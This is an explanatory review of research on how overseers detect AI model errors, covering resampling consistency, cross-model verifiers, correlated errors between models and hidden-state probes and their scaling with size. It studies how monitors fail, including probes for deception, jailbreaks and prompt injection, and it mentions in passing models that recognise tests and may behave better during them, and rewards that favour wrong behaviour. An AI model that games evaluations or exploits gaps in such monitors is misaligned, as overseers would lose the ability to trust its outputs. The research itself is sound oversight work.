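Hägele and colleagues drew at least 30 samples per question from Qwen3 reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a proxy for difficulty. As the models grew, incoherence (the share of error due to variance) fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Total error fell with size in every group, so where incoherence rose, bias was shrinking faster than variance.

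Hägele and colleagues saw a clearer rise in incoherence with model size when they trained small models to imitate, step by step, an algorithm for finding the minimum of a function. Larger versions learned the right target faster than they learned to follow a steady path to it. A third result is much weaker evidence because it comes from a survey in which people ranked AI systems, humans and organisations by intelligence and coherence. In their summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence inconsistent.

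The researchers consider the effect of length more robust. Errors by Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer, and when they took more actions to fix software. When the researchers split the attempts at each question by reasoning length, the longer attempts had more incoherence in their errors but similar accuracy, so the greater difficulty of longer tasks does not fully explain the effect.

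These findings are compatible with those of Tan and colleagues, who used short factual questions that models answer without long reasoning. Mistakes on such questions probably come from something the model has learned, so they tend to recur. In a long calculation or a software task, each step is another chance for two attempts to diverge. Qwen3's failures on easy questions also became more consistent as model size increased, as expected from the results on short factual questions. If this explanation is right, consistency measures should lose the most value on short questions that a strong model usually gets right, and less on long, difficult tasks. No experiment has yet tested both patterns with the same models and measures, and Tan and colleagues do not establish what causes self-consistent errors.

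Even when failures vary, semantic entropy may not show which attempt failed. The model that answers A 40% of the time has an entropy of 1.09 on that question whether a reviewer is looking at A, B or C. The reviewer can use the score to flag the question as unreliable, but not to tell that model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Some long tasks may also produce consistent failures. If the training reward favours the wrong behaviour, Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate as models become more capable, because a better model optimises that reward more reliably. They do not think this problem meaningfully affected their test tasks. Repeated sampling would miss such failures for the same reason it misses a learned misconception.

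Disagreement can also fade in long factual answers. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked individual claims in long answers from Qwen3 models against the web and computed the semantic entropy of the unsupported ones. At 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy averaged 0.255 for the first unsupported claim in a run and 0.167 for those that directly followed. Chakrabarti argues that once a false claim is in the text, the model can continue from it fluently and with little uncertainty.

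Both averages were higher in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, at 0.365 and 0.264. Follow-on claims fell from 86% of unsupported claims in that model to 69% in the larger one, so a larger share of follow-on errors does not explain the larger model's lower entropy. But the averages cover only unsupported claims, and if entropy fell as much on true claims, the ranking would not have suffered.

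### Checking with a second model

Resampling a model can't reveal the errors it makes consistently, but a different model may not make the same ones. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. The overlap is low partly because Llama is larger and probably answers many of these questions correctly.

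Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a cross-model probe. They give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and train a probe on the verifier's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (verifier's probe)

They choose the weight λ on a separate set of answers. The verifier reads the answer only once, so this takes much less compute than sampling ten more answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, adding a verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87, and on other errors from 0.92 to 0.94. In the earlier illustration, where the self-consistent share of errors rises from 20% to 60%, the combined probe's overall AUROC would fall only from 0.93 to 0.90.

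The choice of verifier affects how to interpret the gain. The table shows AUROC on Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, where that model's own probe scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

With the large verifiers, nearly all of the improvement came from the verifier's own probe. That amounts to having a more knowledgeable model mark the answer, which isn't possible for the most capable model available. The small verifiers are closer to the case where no stronger verifier exists. Neither beat the first model's own probe, but combining either one with that probe still added 0.01 to 0.02, and the verifier from a different family added more.

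### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model is a less useful check if models make more similar errors as they improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers.

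The 60% figure counts only questions that both models get wrong, so it does not contradict the 9.6% overlap. For example, if a second model is wrong on a quarter of the questions where the first makes a self-consistent error, and gives the same wrong answer on 40% of those, the overlap is 10%. The overlap also counts only free-text errors that the second model repeats in every sample, which is a stricter test than choosing the same option once.

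Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key could also make strong models look alike. If the key is wrong and two models both give the true answer, they are counted as sharing an error. Such cases make up a larger share of recorded errors as real errors become rarer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

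κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, it is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If they agree 75% of the time, κ is 0.28. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models had higher κ, and the trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend. An error in the answer key would still raise κ, because the measure counts any agreement beyond what accuracy predicts.

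Shared errors can distort the results when one model grades another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer is marked correct whenever the key contains the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers to be correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51%, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5 7B).

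Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) extends it to forecasts of real events. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But forecasting errors can be correlated without any shared mistake, since an unforeseeable event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

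The choice of second model still matters. On the two-option TruthfulQA questions, Begin and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which models pair well. They collected answers from 38 models to open-ended prompts and measured how much better a compression program shrinks two models' answers together than separately. Texts that share more patterns compress better together. They adjusted this measure for character frequency so that it mainly reflects the order of the text.

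They then compared the models' errors on ten other benchmarks, using a version of κ that adjusts for how tempting each question's wrong answers are. It averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, where zero is the level expected by chance. Part of the excess over chance may arise because some questions are hard for every model. Difference in meaning between two models' answers predicted almost nothing about their shared errors, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139. Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy, so their results help an overseer choose between models of similar strength but do not show whether shared errors grow with capability.

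## Probes on hidden states and model size

If a model makes the same error in every sample, disagreement between samples can't reveal it, but a probe on the model's hidden states may detect it. A probe's AUROC depends on both the model and how researchers train and test the probe, and some of their choices distort comparisons between model sizes.

### How researchers train and test a probe

Researchers first decide what the labels record, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model's own answer was right. They then choose the token at which to read the hidden state. The state at the end of the question reflects only the question and how the model processed it, while the state at the end of the answer also reflects what the model wrote. *HARISSA* (2026) reports that the later state predicts correctness better.

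A probe that reads only the question may learn which questions are hard for any model. In *HARISSA*, a text classifier without access to the hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, it reached only 0.53, so a probe that does well there must use something other than the wording of the question.

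Results also depend on which layer is read. Wu and Wei tested every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models on true and false statements. The first layer performed near chance, and the best layer was 64% to 80% of the way through the network. Reading the last layer instead of the best one raised the error (1 − AUROC) by 0.084 in the smallest model but by only 0.018 in the largest. A study that always read the last layer would therefore overstate how much size helps.

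Logistic regression is the usual way to fit the probe, but there is a simpler one. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, average the hidden states for questions the model answered correctly (μ₁) and incorrectly (μ₀), then measure where a new hidden state h lies along the line between the two averages:

score = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where w = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2

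A probe must be tested on examples it has not seen, and its score should be compared with that of a simple baseline that uses only superficial cues. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model's program will pass its tests. The researchers used one attempt per task so that no task could appear in both the training and the test data. Over 50 random splits, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a baseline that used only prompt length.

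The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, can affect a probe's performance more than the choice of layer does. Across 2,000 probes for detecting deception, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variation in performance to the system prompt.

Picking the best layer on a small sample makes a probe look better than it is. Suppose a probe's true AUROC is 0.70 at each of ten layers, and a researcher tests every layer on 50 right and 50 wrong answers. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.05. If the estimates were independent, the highest of the ten would average about 0.78. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers give similar results, but it can grow with model size because larger models usually have more layers to choose from. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the layer on 10,000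 trivia questions that they don't use afterwards.

### Two scaling laws for probe error

Wu and Wei carried out the largest test of how probes change with model size. They first found that vocabulary alone often predicts the label in public safety datasets. On 14 of these datasets, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 1.00. They therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs, in which two examples differ only in the words that decide the label. Each dataset has about a million or more training examples and a fixed test set of 36,000. In the truth dataset, no type of fact, such as who is married to whom, appears in both training and test.

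They trained two kinds of probe on 20 base models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels. One uses a single layer at the last token, while the other uses all layers at every token and takes the highest smoothed score. The table gives results for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5. Its last two columns show how many labels were needed to reduce the error to 0.20 for the smallest and largest models.

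| Task | What the probe must detect | Fitted error at 1 billion parameters | Error multiplier per doubling | Labels, 0.5 billion | Labels, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | A false statement | 0.147 | 0.86 | 310,000 | 480 |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with a user's false claim | 0.115 | 0.75 | 5,200 | 280 |
| Policy violation | Content that breaks the policy clause shown with it | 0.129 | 0.89 | 200,000 | 1,100 |
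| General harm | A harmful request | 0.054 | 0.75 | 600 | 32 or fewer |
| Jailbreak | A harmful request inside text written to make the model comply | 0.172 | 0.87 | 430,000 | 540 |
| Prompt injection | A harmful request inside data such as an email | 0.093 | 0.88 | 2,700 | 34 |

With a million labels, the fall in error on truth from 0.18 to 0.056 across the seven Qwen2.5 models closely follows a power law:

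E(N) = A × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, A = 0.147 and α = 0.216. Each doubling of N multiplies the error by 2^(−0.216), or 0.86, so the absolute reduction shrinks as models grow. One doubling removes 0.025 from an error of 0.18, but only 0.008 from an error of 0.056.

The second law adds the number of labels, D. With no labels the probe guesses, which gives an error of 0.5. As labels accumulate, the error falls towards E(N):

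E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

For truth on Qwen2.5, B is 3,427. The 14-billion model has 14.77 billion parameters, so the first law gives a best error of E(N) = 0.147 × 14.77^(−0.216) = 0.082, which is 0.418 below the error from guessing. With 17,000 labels, D√N is about 65,300, and the last fraction is 3,427/68,700, or 0.05. The predicted error is therefore the best error plus about 5% of 0.418, or 0.082 + 0.021 = 0.103. The measured error was 0.10 at about 17,000 labels. For the smallest model with the same number of labels, the formula gives about 0.245.

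The label law fits less closely than the size law. On truth, its predictions were typically off by 0.030 and at worst by 0.115. The number of labels needed to get halfway from chance to the best error fell overall from about 8,200 to 240 as models grew, but it rose from 975 at 3 billion parameters to 2,132 at 7 billion.

The benefit of size also depends on the model family. On the truth task, each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma 4, 0.86 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 in OLMo-3 and 0.93 in Ministral 3. Error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and family, though for policy violation in Gemma 4 each doubling reduced it by only about 3%.

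These trends are clear only across several model sizes. When Wu and Wei fitted the size law to neighbouring pairs of Qwen2.5 models, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. It was negative for one of the six pairs, suggesting that probes get worse with size. Every fit to three or more neighbouring sizes showed an improvement.

The laws are also useful for forecasting. When the size law was fitted to the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, 68% of its predictions for the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models fell within 0.02 of the measured error, compared with only 23% of predictions that simply reused the 3-billion-parameter model's error.

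On this task, probes improved with further pretraining and post-training as well as with model size. Wu and Wei applied the simpler, last-token probe to OLMo-3 7B during its pretraining. The error on truth fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.111 in the finished base model, and post-training reduced it further, to 0.096. The post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 also had lower errors than the base models at all seven sizes.

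### Why judging statements differs from catching errors

In all six tasks, the probes evaluate text that the researchers supplied, including the assistant's agreement in the sycophancy dataset.

Suppose a probe perfectly separates true from false versions of the facts a model has learned, and guesses on the rest. When it compares the two versions of one fact, its error is half the share of facts the model lacks. An error of 0.18 would mean the model lacks 36% of the facts, and 0.056 would mean 11%. The error would fall with model size much as Wu and Wei measured, but the probe would still be guessing on the facts the model lacks, which are the source of many of the model's wrong answers.

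Real probes may do better, because Ahdritz and colleagues found that hidden states can also indicate when a model lacks a fact. But a firmly learned misconception may look the same as a fact there. Researchers have to label a model's own answers to measure how well probes catch its errors, so the mix of errors in the test changes with the model.

### Is there a minimum size?

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 500 trivia questions. They trained probes on the hidden states just before the answer and at its first four tokens to predict whether the answer would be correct. They conclude that no reliable signal exists below about 400 million parameters. The table gives the AUROC before the answer and the best AUROC at any of the five positions.

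| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | AUROC before the answer | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 13.2% | 0.619 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 9.6% | 0.481 | 0.583 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 21.0% | 0.631 | 0.668 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 33.3% | 0.663 | 0.726 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 0.658 | 0.705 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 43.8% | 0.603 | 0.660 |
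| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 64.1% | 0.630 | 0.671 |

These figures don't support a threshold in model size. Only Pythia-160M is near chance, and its AUROC has a standard error of about 0.045 because it answered just 48 questions correctly. The smallest model's best AUROC is slightly higher than Qwen2.5-7B's. Within the Pythia family, the best AUROC rises up to 1.4 billion parameters, then falls at 6.9 billion. One drop in one family is weak evidence of a decline, but these results don't show the steady improvement found on statements that researchers wrote.

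*Caught in the Act* (2025) trained a probe to detect deceptive arguments from a model's hidden states, removed the direction the probe had used, and trained another on what remained. In models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, accuracy was very sensitive to this removal, while larger models had tens or hundreds of usable directions. Accuracy before any removal also rose with size, but the larger models were better at producing deceptive arguments on request, which may have made their examples easier to classify.

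### Predicting success from the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes at the end of trivia questions and applied them to questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. The signal was strongest and most consistent in the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, and larger models needed fewer examples. The six models also differ in developer and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

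Testing the probes on different topics helps show what they learned. On new trivia questions, a classifier using a separate model's numerical representation of the question did slightly better than the probes. On birth years, the probes beat the best alternative by 10 to 22 points of AUROC, so they had captured something about each model's own knowledge. No method predicted success well on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

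*What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports that probes on larger models better estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Their Brier score improved from 0.157 for Qwen3 1.7B to 0.121 for Qwen3 14B. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. But higher model accuracy alone can produce such a change. Predicting the model's overall accuracy for every question scores about 0.16 when that accuracy is 80% and 0.12 when it is 86%, even though it doesn't distinguish between questions.

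Longer reasoning can make success harder to predict. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems at three levels of reasoning effort and took the most common of five answers to each problem. As effort increased, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 91.4% and then 92.0%, while the AUROC of a linear probe on the question fell from 0.78 to 0.70 and then 0.64. The model's weights were the same at all three levels, so the drop was not due to model size.

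A probe applied to the hidden state before reasoning begins has no access to the reasoning that follows, so some loss is unsurprising. A small neural network trained on the same hidden states scored 0.79, 0.67 and 0.76, which suggests that at the highest effort they still held much of the information, but in a form that a linear probe could not use. But both sets of figures are uncertain because only 8% of answers were wrong. From Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B to 7B, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.79 for single answers but rose from 0.76 to 0.80 for majority votes, so these models show no clear effect of size.

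### Hidden error awareness

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) probe the hidden state at the end of a finished solution, when the probe can use everything the model wrote. They use "hidden error awareness" to describe cases where a probe detects an error that the text does not reveal. In Qwen2.5 3B, for example, a probe on the first reasoning step reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that read the text of that step. This shows that the hidden states contain information about the error, but it does not show that the model uses that information.

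Each probe was trained on 100 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. For the cross-validated AUROC, these problems were split into fifths, and each fifth was used to test a probe trained on the other four. For some models, the probe was also tested on 200 separate problems.

| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy | Cross-validated AUROC | AUROC on separate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
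| 3 billion | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| 7 billion | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| 14 billion | 65% | 0.762 | not reported |
| 32 billion | 53% | 0.956 | not reported |
| 72 billion | 33% | 0.977 | not reported |

The cross-validated figures dip at 7 and 14 billion parameters and then recover. Yuan and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models make fewer errors, but that these errors are less systematic and harder to separate. They also suggest that larger models represent their errors in a more orderly way.

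On the separate problems, the 1.5-billion model's AUROC drops by 0.19 and ends slightly below the 7-billion model's, which leaves the 3-billion model as the exception. Yuan and colleagues chose the best layer using the same 100 problems, but that would normally inflate an AUROC of this size by only a few hundredths, so the two sets of solutions may also have differed in some other way. The recovery at 32 and 72 billion parameters has not been tested on separate problems.

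The accuracies are a larger concern. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 33% of the problems and the 3-billion-parameter model solved 53%, which is implausible if accuracy reflects mathematical ability. One possible cause is the 512-token limit that Yuan and colleagues set for the reasoning. A model that writes longer solutions may reach the limit before it gives an answer, and the solution then counts as wrong.

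Such a cut-off would also be easy for a probe to detect, because a hidden state in the middle of a calculation differs from one just after a final answer. If 90% of the wrong solutions were cut off and the probe detected all of them, an AUROC of 0.70 on the remaining errors would give an overall AUROC of 0.97. Yuan and colleagues do not report how many solutions reached the limit, so this remains a guess. This explanation is less likely for the 3-billion-parameter model, whose right and wrong solutions did not differ significantly in length.

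The results show a different pattern when the models are ordered by accuracy instead of size. The four Qwen2.5 models that solved at most 53% of the problems all have a cross-validated AUROC above 0.91, while the two that solved more than 60% have AUROCs below 0.77. This could mean that errors become harder to detect as models become more accurate, but cut-off solutions would produce the same pattern, because they would lower accuracy and raise AUROC.

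Comparing several attempts at the same problem is a better-controlled test, because it holds the problem's difficulty constant. Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and kept the problems that had both right and wrong solutions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average error score was 0.391 for wrong solutions and 0.154 for right ones. The gap was much smaller in the 14-billion-parameter model, at 0.502 and 0.454. The most accurate model, at 76%, was a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Its wrong solutions scored slightly lower than its right ones, but the difference was not significant. The signal was therefore weakest in the two most accurate models, though these comparisons used only 18 and 14 problems.

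The probes also transferred poorly. When Yuan and colleagues applied probes trained on mathematics to ARC-Challenge, a set of non-mathematical reasoning questions, their AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.55.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

Probe strength also fails to rise steadily with model size for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. This property is unrelated to errors, but it matters because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that the probe signal for evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size. But they had few sizes in most families, and their main analysis left out Qwen, where the signal did not follow the trend. They also scored each probe by how far its AUROC was from 0.5 in either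 direction.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeated the test with more sizes per family, including six of Qwen2.5. Each probe was the difference between the average hidden states for test and deployment examples, computed from 203 pairs. Manek applied each probe to 400 prompts and also asked the models directly whether each prompt was a test or deployment prompt. Depth in the table is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end.

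| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |

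As Qwen2.5 models get larger, the AUROC rises, dips at 7 billion parameters, then partly recovers. In Gemma 2, it falls with each increase in size. Llama 3.2 1B has the highest AUROC of all, 0.873, but the 3-billion-parameter version reaches only 0.694.

The probe probably doesn't fully explain the decline in Gemma 2, because accuracy also fell when Manek asked the models directly. The Qwen2.5 results are harder to interpret. Manek chose the best layer using the same 400 prompts that were used to compute the final score. Manek also built the probe from hidden states at a single answer token but averaged over all tokens in the prompt when testing it, so a low score may mean only that this procedure suited the model badly.

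Manek suggests that larger models may represent the difference between tests and deployment more abstractly and make it available in earlier layers. But in the two largest Qwen2.5 models, the best layer was the first or second, where the network has done little processing. The probe may therefore have detected words that are more common in tests. Wu and Wei's minimal pairs largely remove such cues, and on them first-layer probes performed near chance in every Qwen2.5 model.

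## What hidden states add to what the output already shows

A probe for errors can have a high AUROC and still add nothing to what an overseer can learn from the model's output. The model's final hidden state determines its token probabilities, so the probe may just learn to measure the model's confidence, which the output already shows.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), a linear regression on hidden states recovered a text's average log-probability moderately well. Adding log-probability to a probe for grammatical correctness barely improved it, which suggests that the probe already had most of the information in log-probability. The scaling laws for probe error describe how well probes work alone, so they don't measure how much information a probe adds to the output.

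### Measuring incremental value

The incremental value of hidden states is the improvement they bring to a detector that already uses the output:

gain = AUROC(output signals + hidden states) − AUROC(output signals)

Partial correlation asks a similar question about a single probe: do its scores still rise with the error among cases where the output looks equally risky? Let P be the probe's score, E the error, and C a risk score from the output, such as one minus the highest token probability. Then

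r(P, E | C) = [r(P, E) − r(P, C) × r(C, E)] / √[(1 − r(P, C)²) × (1 − r(C, E)²)]

Suppose C has a correlation of 0.70 with the error, and a researcher compares two probes.

| | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the error | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Correlation with the output's risk score | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Partial correlation with the error | 0 | 0.34 |

Only the second probe adds information beyond the output's risk score, because it can separate cases with the same score. The first tracks the error only as far as that score does, though the two probes look equally good when each is evaluated alone.

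### The error signal left after controlling for confidence

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, applied this idea to 26 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model over Wikipedia text. For each token, record the loss, the highest probability the model gave to any token, and the length of the hidden-state vector at a chosen layer.
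2. Fit a regression that predicts the loss from the other two numbers, and label each token by whether its loss was higher than predicted.
3. Train a linear probe on the hidden states to predict this label.
4. On other text, compute the partial correlation between the ranks of the probe's scores and the ranks of the losses, controlling for the highest probability and the vector length.

An "error" here is a token to which the model assigned a lower probability than its confidence suggested, which is not the same as a wrong answer. A stricter version also controls for the loss that a small neural network predicts from the final layer. Any remaining signal is information from an earlier layer that this network did not extract from the final one.

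In GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the probe's correlation with the loss was 0.514. It fell to 0.289 after controlling for confidence and vector length, and to 0.140 after also controlling for the final layer. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and vector length removed an average of 60% of the correlation, ranging from 44% to 76% depending on the model.

An overseer with all the token probabilities can compute their entropy as well as find the highest one. When Carmichael added entropy to the first set of controls, the correlation fell from 0.289 to 0.211 in GPT-2 and from 0.240 to 0.103 in Qwen2.5 7B. The lower figures are closer to what a probe would add for such an overseer. In Qwen2.5 7B, the final-layer network left a correlation of 0.137, compared with 0.103 after adding entropy, although entropy depends only on the final layer. So even the stricter version can count information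 in the output as something the probe adds.

### Does size or training recipe drive the loss?

The table gives the correlations for two families and for Mistral 7B, which has the same number of layers as Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | After controlling for confidence | After also controlling for the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.215 | 0.059 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.275 | 0.127 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.144 |
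| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.137 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.237 | 0.103 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |

In Qwen2.5, the remaining signal stayed between 0.21 and 0.28 as model size grew 64-fold, with no significant trend. In GPT-2, it stayed between 0.29 and 0.30 from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In Llama, however, it fell by two thirds between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Carmichael treats any signal up to 0.15 as too weak to distinguish from a failed probe, and the two larger Llama models are in that range.

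At 3 billion parameters, the signal in Qwen2.5 is 2.9 times as strong as in Llama. Carmichael trained each probe from seven random starting points, and the weakest Qwen result (0.225) was more than twice the strongest Llama result (0.102), so chance in training the probe does not explain the gap. These runs don't measure how much the signal would vary if the developers retrained the language models.

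Size does not explain the contrast between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B either. Both have 32 layers, 32 attention heads (parallel components that move information between tokens) and hidden states with 4,096 entries. Some other difference in how Meta and Mistral built or trained them must explain the contrast, but this comparison is not enough to determine which one.

The Pythia models allow a better-controlled test, because their developers trained all sizes on the same text with nearly the same method.

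| Pythia parameters | Layers | Attention heads | After controlling for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 8 | 0.301 |
| 160 million | 12 | 12 | 0.382 |
| 410 million | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| 2.8 billion | 32 | 32 | 0.208 |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 32 | 0.240 |
| 12 billion | 36 | 40 | 0.238 |

The signal nearly vanishes in the two models with 24 layers and 16 heads, but persists in the 1-billion-parameter model, which is between them in size. Another 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a version of the text without duplicates, scored 0.100. These drops do not follow model size. But among the other six models, the two smallest have the strongest signals, so the signal may also weaken slightly with size.

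Carmichael concludes that the configuration of layers and heads determines whether the signal survives under a given training recipe. If configuration made no difference, the chance that this pair would be the two lowest of the eight would be 1 in 28. But the models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also share a configuration, so the chance that either matching pair would be lowest is 2 in 28, or about 7%. The retrained 1.4-billion-parameter model strengthens the case but adds no new configuration.

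The signal also rose and fell during training. Carmichael followed the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters through ten checkpoints. Early on, both had correlations of about 0.3. By step 16,000, these had fallen to 0.134 and 0.123, respectively. The smaller model recovered to 0.246 by the end. The larger one rose to 0.214 at step 64,000, then fell to 0.106 by the end, while its predictions of text kept improving. The signal can therefore weaken as prediction improves, but the smaller model's recovery shows that this doesn't always happen. A score from one checkpoint is also unreliable evidence about a model's design, since stopping the 1.4-billion model's training at step 64,000 would have given a correlation about twice its final value.

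Some of the low scores may also come from probes trained on too little data. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, the correlation jumped from about 0.15 to 0.215 when Carmichael increased the probe's training data from 450 to 600 tokens for each entry of the hidden state. Most other models had only 350 tokens per entry. Carmichael argues that the probes for models with weak signals still had enough data in absolute terms (more than a million tokens for the larger Llama models). More flexible probes also did not recover a strong signal in Llama 3.2 3B. On balance, training recipe and configuration explain these results better than size does, but no experiment has varied one part of the recipe at a time.

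Instruction tuning did little harm. The correlation changed by −0.009 to +0.035 in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and rose by 0.097 in the smallest model.

### How many extra errors does a probe catch?

Carmichael tested whether the remaining signal helps on real questions by applying the Wikipedia probes to three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini). The models answered questions from SQuAD (about supplied passages), MedQA (about medicine) and TruthfulQA. Carmichael flagged the riskiest 20% of answers according to the probe and, separately, the riskiest 20% according to the model's confidence. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task, 10.9% to 13.4% of the errors were flagged by the probe but not by confidence. In the other two, both with Phi-3 Mini, the figures were 6.6% and 4.1%.

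A random score would also catch some errors that confidence misses. If confidence flags 35% of the errors, a score that flags a random fifth of the answers would catch about a fifth of the other 65%, which is 13% of all errors. In the earlier test on next-token predictions by GPT-2, the random baseline was 13.0%, and the probe reached 14.9%.

Carmichael did not calculate a random baseline for the question-answering tasks, but we can bound it for Qwen2.5 7B on MedQA. The model got 40% of the questions wrong, so flagging 20% of its answers could catch at most half of the errors. If flagging by confidence did at least as well as chance, it caught between 20% and 50% of them. A random score would then have caught another 10% to 16% of the errors. The probe added 13.4%, which is within that range, so the result does not show that the probe did better than a random score.

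Using both signals also means checking more answers than using one. Confidence was the more precise signal at every flag rate, so an overseer might do better to flag more answers using confidence alone. A fair test would compare the two signals together with confidence alone at the same total number of flags.

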